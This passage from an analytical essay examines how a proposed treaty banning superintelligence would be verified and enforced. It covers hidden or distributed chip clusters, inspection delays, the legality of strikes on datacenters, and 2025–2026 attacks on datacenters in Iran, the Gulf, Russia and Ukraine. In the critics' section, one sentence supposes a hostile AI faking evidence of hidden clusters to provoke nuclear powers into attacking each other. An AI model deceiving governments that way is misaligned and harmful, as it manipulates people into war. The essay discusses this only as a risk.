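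The online draft also relies on intelligence agencies, informants and surprise visits. Members promise not to hide sites from one another's satellites, and they offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The suspected country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The suspected country and the country that complained must both approve the inspectors, who are chosen from lists agreed in advance. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

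### Missed sites

Nobody has a full list of the world's advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has located the buildings that house 15 percent of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments could find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

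Satellites reliably spot datacenters that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size can exceed the training limit in a little over a day. Inspectors depend on paperwork and informants to find these smaller sites, which employ fewer people who might report a violation.

Scher worries that the United States and China would each hide some chips before the count began. The long negotiation that a treaty needs would also give a cheating government time to build a secret site before inspectors arrived.

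A cheater could also split the work across many sites. Suppose a government put 16 H100s in each of 100 ordinary buildings and linked them. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if the links caused no delay. In practice the links would slow the training, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data. The network would be illegal, since the drafts count linked chips as one cluster, but no single building would look unusual from above. This is why the drafts ban research into training across scattered sites, and they depend heavily on that ban.

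The seabed is a less promising hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that power and cooling were manageable but repairs were not. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had an interruption about every three hours, and technicians can't easily reach hardware in a sealed underwater capsule. Satellites would probably not detect the heat of a working site, but they could detect the shipyards and cable-laying ships needed to build it. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely build underground or disguise a data center as a factory.

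Repairs are a much smaller obstacle to a run that only just exceeds the treaty's limit than to months of secret training. At Meta's rate of failure, a 17.5-hour run on 16,000 chips would stop about six times.

### False alarms and countries outside the treaty

Searching harder for small sites also flags more innocent ones. Aluminium smelters use as much electricity as large datacenters, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 buildings that could each hold 1,000 chips, that five of them do, and that the search wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The inspectors' list would then have about 100 innocent sites and at most five guilty ones. At 20 visits a year, they would take about five years to visit every site on the list, while each guilty site could break the limit in 12 days.

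An inspection may not settle the matter either. Inspectors can easily recognize a datacenter, but they may not be able to tell what its chips were used for last month. A government might also stall to protect military secrets unrelated to AI, which would look just like cheating from the outside.

A country that never joined has no duty to keep a register or admit inspectors. The council may ask it for information, but the country may decline. MIRI mainly proposes to deny it chips. The coalition would control the factories, and the chips the country already had would wear out and become obsolete. That should work against a country with no chips, but it would take years against one with a large stock, and research outside the treaty could meanwhile reduce the number of chips needed. While the country still had working chips, the coalition would have to judge its intentions from satellite images,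 intercepted messages and defectors' accounts.

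## From a breach to an attack: the steps, the law and the risk of war

### Complaint or attack

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets a member state that suspects a breach either complain or attack.

The complaint procedure applies only between members. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining state can ask the council to step in or order an inspection. If the council finds a breach, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

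Scher and colleagues, whose version has the same deadlines, adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and cut the time for an explanation from ten days to five. They hope members will then be willing to wait for a ruling before attacking. But five days for the explanation and one to admit inspectors add up to six, plus the time the council needs to vote. In six days, a cluster of about 2,000 H100s running at full speed could pass the treaty's limit on training.

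Members don't have to wait, however. Article XII lets any single member with "credible evidence" of an attempt at ASI take "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attack. Nobody votes on this beforehand, and the draft doesn't specify what makes evidence credible or who else has to see it.

The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions and other milder steps normally come first, but a member can skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the attacking member decides which situations qualify. A large cluster can break the training limit within hours, so nearly any large site would qualify.

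The draft puts some limits on the attacker. The attacker must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop, either at the start or "as soon as security permits". It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and can call for sanctions on the attacker or take away its AI hardware if it finds the attack unjustified. That review may come too late, because a bombed country would have to decide whether to retaliate long before the council ruled.

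The main text of MIRI's paper is worded more mildly, but the treaty text in its appendix gives any single member the same power, in almost the same words. The main difference is in the review, because MIRI's two-seat council could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's agreement. Scher and colleagues say they could have left force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do, but they spelled it out because they think a clear threat deters better and is harder to misuse.

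### Outsiders and countries that leave

Members may enforce the ban against a country outside the treaty, including one that has left. They may attack it on the same evidence as they would a member, but it has no right to the complaint procedure. Under Article XV, a departing member gives 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must surrender or disable every cluster above 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips.

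The drafters did this deliberately. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Scher and colleagues note that the sanctions that followed didn't stop its programme. But it is hard to see who would make the United States dismantle its AI industry if it decided to leave. Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. If engineers could make them reliable, these devices would be a much more believable threat between nuclear powers than an airstrike.

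### Whether the attack would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids countries to use or threaten force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The draft treaty relies on Article 51, and adds that ASI could arrive so quickly that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive.

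Lawyers disagree about when Article 51 allows force. Some read it literally and allow force only once an attack has begun. Many accept pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept preventive force, used against a danger that might arise later. Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, explains that other governments tolerate pre-emption as a last resort but blame a state that attacks preventively, because it still had peaceful options.

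Most strikes on a datacenter would be preventive. A country that is training an AI hasn't attacked anyone and may not want to. Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the country would kill everyone by mistake, and the law of self-defence deals with attacks rather than accidents. Weise (2010) argued in a law review for allowing preventive force against nuclear proliferation, but only by a state that the weapons specifically threaten. The draft treaty's members could meet that test because they declare that ASI anywhere threatens all of them, but the test would then no longer limit who may attack.

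The members can't solve this by agreeing among themselves that such attacks are legal, because under Article 103, obligations in the Charter override those in any other treaty. A member has at least arguably consented to force on its own territory, though it might withdraw that consent if an attack was imminent. A non-member hasn't consented, and under the general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't bind a country that hasn't accepted it. The open warnings that Yudkowsky wants are also legally doubtful, since threatening force is unlawful if using it would be.

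A Security Council resolution would remove most of these problems. It needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. If all five had joined the treaty, they might well authorise a strike on a small country, but none would authorise one on itself.

Leaders who expected to die if they did not strike would probably strike regardless of the law. But the law would affect how everyone else reacted, especially whether the target's allies saw the attack as enforcement of a rule or as the start of a war.

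### What happened after Osirak and the strikes on Iran

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. Yudkowsky has written that without this strike Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Sullivan, however, cites evidence found after the 2003 invasion that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into "a nuclear weapons program where one did not previously exist". Saddam increased the number of scientists and the funding at the site tenfold, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning nuclear material into a bomb. Sullivan thinks Iraq might have succeeded if an American-led coalition hadn't bombed the site again in 1991.

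The strike did not persuade other governments either. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it as a violation of the Charter and pointed out that Iraq had accepted international inspections.

If Sullivan is right, a bombed country may respond by putting more effort into its program and hiding it better. Under a working treaty, that would be harder to do with AI chips because the coalition would control the factories that make them, but easier if the country already had a second stock.

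In June 2025, Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly call the American strike limited, but more attacks followed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and attacked the Natanz enrichment site again on March 2, as Dawn's *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026) reports. The article argues that governments learn from such attacks to get a nuclear deterrent of their own.

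Russia and China condemned the American strike of 2025, but the Security Council passed no resolution against it, and the United States would have vetoed one. Supporters of the strike base their legal case on more than the nuclear programme. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* relies heavily on years of attacks by Iran and its proxies on Israelis and Americans. A peaceful country with an illegal datacenter would have no such history of attacks. Lawyers also disagree about whether the 2026 war was legal. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends its legality, while Just Security published a letter about the war from more than 100 international law experts and a response from four former senior advisers on the law of war.

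The attacks on Iraq and Iran are very weak precedents for bombing a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, because neither country had any. JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) finds no real risk, at first glance, that the attacks of 2025 and 2026 would turn nuclear, but it warns that Iran might enlist North Korea or Pakistan in a future war.

### North Korea

Yudkowsky takes up that case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He supposes that North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter. He says diplomats should tell North Korea that the project terrifies the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless the country shuts it down. If it refuses, the allies strike. Yudkowsky doesn't think North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for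 them". But he would accept that risk rather than let one country wreck a system that protects all life on Earth.

The milder steps would probably be over quickly. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, so there isn't much left to threaten it with, and Russia could veto any new resolution.

Yudkowsky's guess about retaliation is reasonable if North Korea's leader knows that the attack is limited, because using a nuclear weapon over the loss of a datacenter would end his regime and probably his life. But missiles heading for a datacenter could look to him like the start of a war to overthrow him, especially if the attackers disabled his air defences first. The public statement that the draft treaty requires could reassure him, but only if he received it before or during the attack, and the draft lets the attacker delay it.

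North Korea is also a fairly easy case, because it is poor and, in this scenario, both superpowers oppose it. Russia, however, has thousands of nuclear warheads.

### When a strike would save lives

Suppose, for illustration, that a strike adds a 5 percent chance of a war that kills 2 billion people. That is 100 million expected deaths, or about 1.2 percent of the 8.2 billion people now alive. To save lives on average, the strike must cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.2 percentage points.

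The cut equals the chance that this site would otherwise produce an ASI, times the chance that the ASI would kill everyone, times the chance that the strike would prevent it. The numbers below are invented.

| Site would produce ASI | ASI would kill everyone | Strike would prevent it | Cut in extinction risk | Saves lives on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 38 points | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 4 points | Yes |
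| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.8 points | No |
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 0.95 points | No |
| 1% | 95% | 80% | 0.76 points | No |

So someone who is almost certain that ASI would be fatal should still not attack a site that has only a 1 percent chance of producing it. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that ASI would be fatal should attack a site that has a 50 percent chance of producing it, provided the attack would probably work.

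The treaty's limits are low, so many breaches would fall near the bottom of the table. A hidden cluster of 50 H100s would breach the treaty, but its chance of producing ASI is presumably far below 1 percent, and bombing a nuclear power over it would be indefensible on these numbers. The draft's requirement of proportionality ought to prevent such an attack, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the attack is proportionate.

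A strike can also hit its target and still fail. A trained AI is a file that somebody can copy to another building, so an attack after training has finished might achieve nothing. The same is true if the country has a second site that nobody has found.

The calculation leaves out several things. If the coalition ignores one breach, other countries may stop believing its threats, so a strike is worth more than the table shows. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes extinction much worse and further strengthens the case for a strike. But the total risk of war grows with each strike. If the coalition carried out ten strikes, each with an independent 5 percent chance of starting such a war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 percent.

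### The objection that brinkmanship is the greater danger

One critic of the TIME article asks readers to imagine that Xi Jinping becomes convinced of the danger and threatens to bomb datacenters in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic puts the chance that the United States would comply below 1 percent. Americans would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably hide their datacenters and speed up the research, with less attention to safety. The threat would then make both nuclear war and extinction more likely.

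The critic also argues that a world this frightened would have better options. It could spend trillions of dollars on making AI safe, or cut off a defiant country's chips and internet access. A hostile AI could exploit the policy by faking evidence of hidden clusters to make nuclear powers attack one another.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*. In their version, a coalition of great powers makes the threat, not a single rival. Its members would be obeying the same ban, so giving in to them would be less humiliating. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the policy could lead to war if the other country escalates, and think humanity's survival justifies that risk. Spending more on safety research wouldn't help if a country outside the ban built ASI before the research was finished.

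This reply is fairly convincing when the target is a small country, but much weaker when it is the United States or China. If China left the treaty and kept building, the coalition's warning would recreate the critic's scenario with the countries reversed, and China would have the same reasons to refuse. Force could help the two superpowers make other countries comply, but it can't replace each superpower's own willingness to stop.

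### Sabotage without a ban

Countries might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position. If one country tries to dominate through AI, its rivals have reason to fear that it might lose control of the AI, or keep control and use the AI against them. The rivals can therefore be expected to sabotage the project, at first covertly, for example through cyberattacks, and possibly in the end by bombing its datacenters. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

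Their plan needs less agreement than Yudkowsky and Soares's. A government doesn't have to believe that AI threatens human extinction to fear a rival's dominance, and no country has to sign anything or give up AI. Countries would keep competing in AI chips and weapons while denying the chips to terrorists and rogue states.

An attack would also be harder to predict. The draft treaty sets numerical limits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues let rivals decide what counts as a bid for dominance, and they list setting such thresholds among the problems with no neat solution. The countries most likely to attack each other would also be the ones with the most nuclear weapons. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, open their datacenters to some scrutiny, and build them far from cities. The last two measures would also be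 useful under a treaty. But their plan lets AI improve until a rival becomes alarmed, so if ASI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares think, the sabotage might come too late.

### Datacenters as targets in 2026

Airstrikes on datacenters sounded exotic when Yudkowsky wrote about them in 2023. By late 2026 several countries had carried them out in ordinary wars, for reasons other than his.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Iranian state television said the attack was meant to draw attention to the datacenters' support for enemy military and intelligence work (The Intercept, 2026). The United States and Israel reportedly struck at least two datacenters in Tehran, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

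In October, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian datacenters in eleven days. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex, one to the bank Sberbank and one to the social network VKontakte. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers and that the attacks appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank said whether its supercomputers were damaged. Ukraine called its attacks on datacenters and refineries a "symmetrical response" to Russia's attacks.

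These attacks show that destroying a known datacenter is easy. The buildings are large and full of delicate equipment, and a drone carrying a fairly small explosive load can do lasting damage. Sanctions also make it hard for Russia to replace its chips, much as the treaty's export controls would for a country outside the treaty. A hidden or underground site would be harder to attack, and governments that have watched these wars have more reason to build one.

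The attacks also show that losing a datacenter can disrupt civilian services. Russians lost access to email, taxis and banking, and some courts postponed hearings. The draft treaty asks members to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, which would reduce this harm at declared sites. But a country hiding its chips from the coalition might put them in a building that hospitals depend on.

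That would also make an attack harder to justify legally. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that even in wartime, an attacker must do everything feasible to check that a building is a military target before hitting it, and must otherwise treat it as civilian. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. In Gault's *Data Centers Are War Targets Now* (2026), the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska says that datacenters are lawful targets only in very limited situations, when a military uses them, and that attackers can rarely be sure of this. A company training a medical AI might be on the way to ASI without contributing anything to a military. The draft treaty calls for attackers to protect civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and doesn't explain why such a site would be a lawful target.

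Ukraine's campaign is the closest thing to a test of how a nuclear power reacts when someone bombs its datacenters. Russia kept to conventional weapons, which is mildly reassuring. On October 19, one of its ballistic missiles destroyed a datacenter of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports. But Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years, and Russia had already endured attacks on its refineries and power stations. A country at peace might react very differently to a first strike from a coalition that included the United States.
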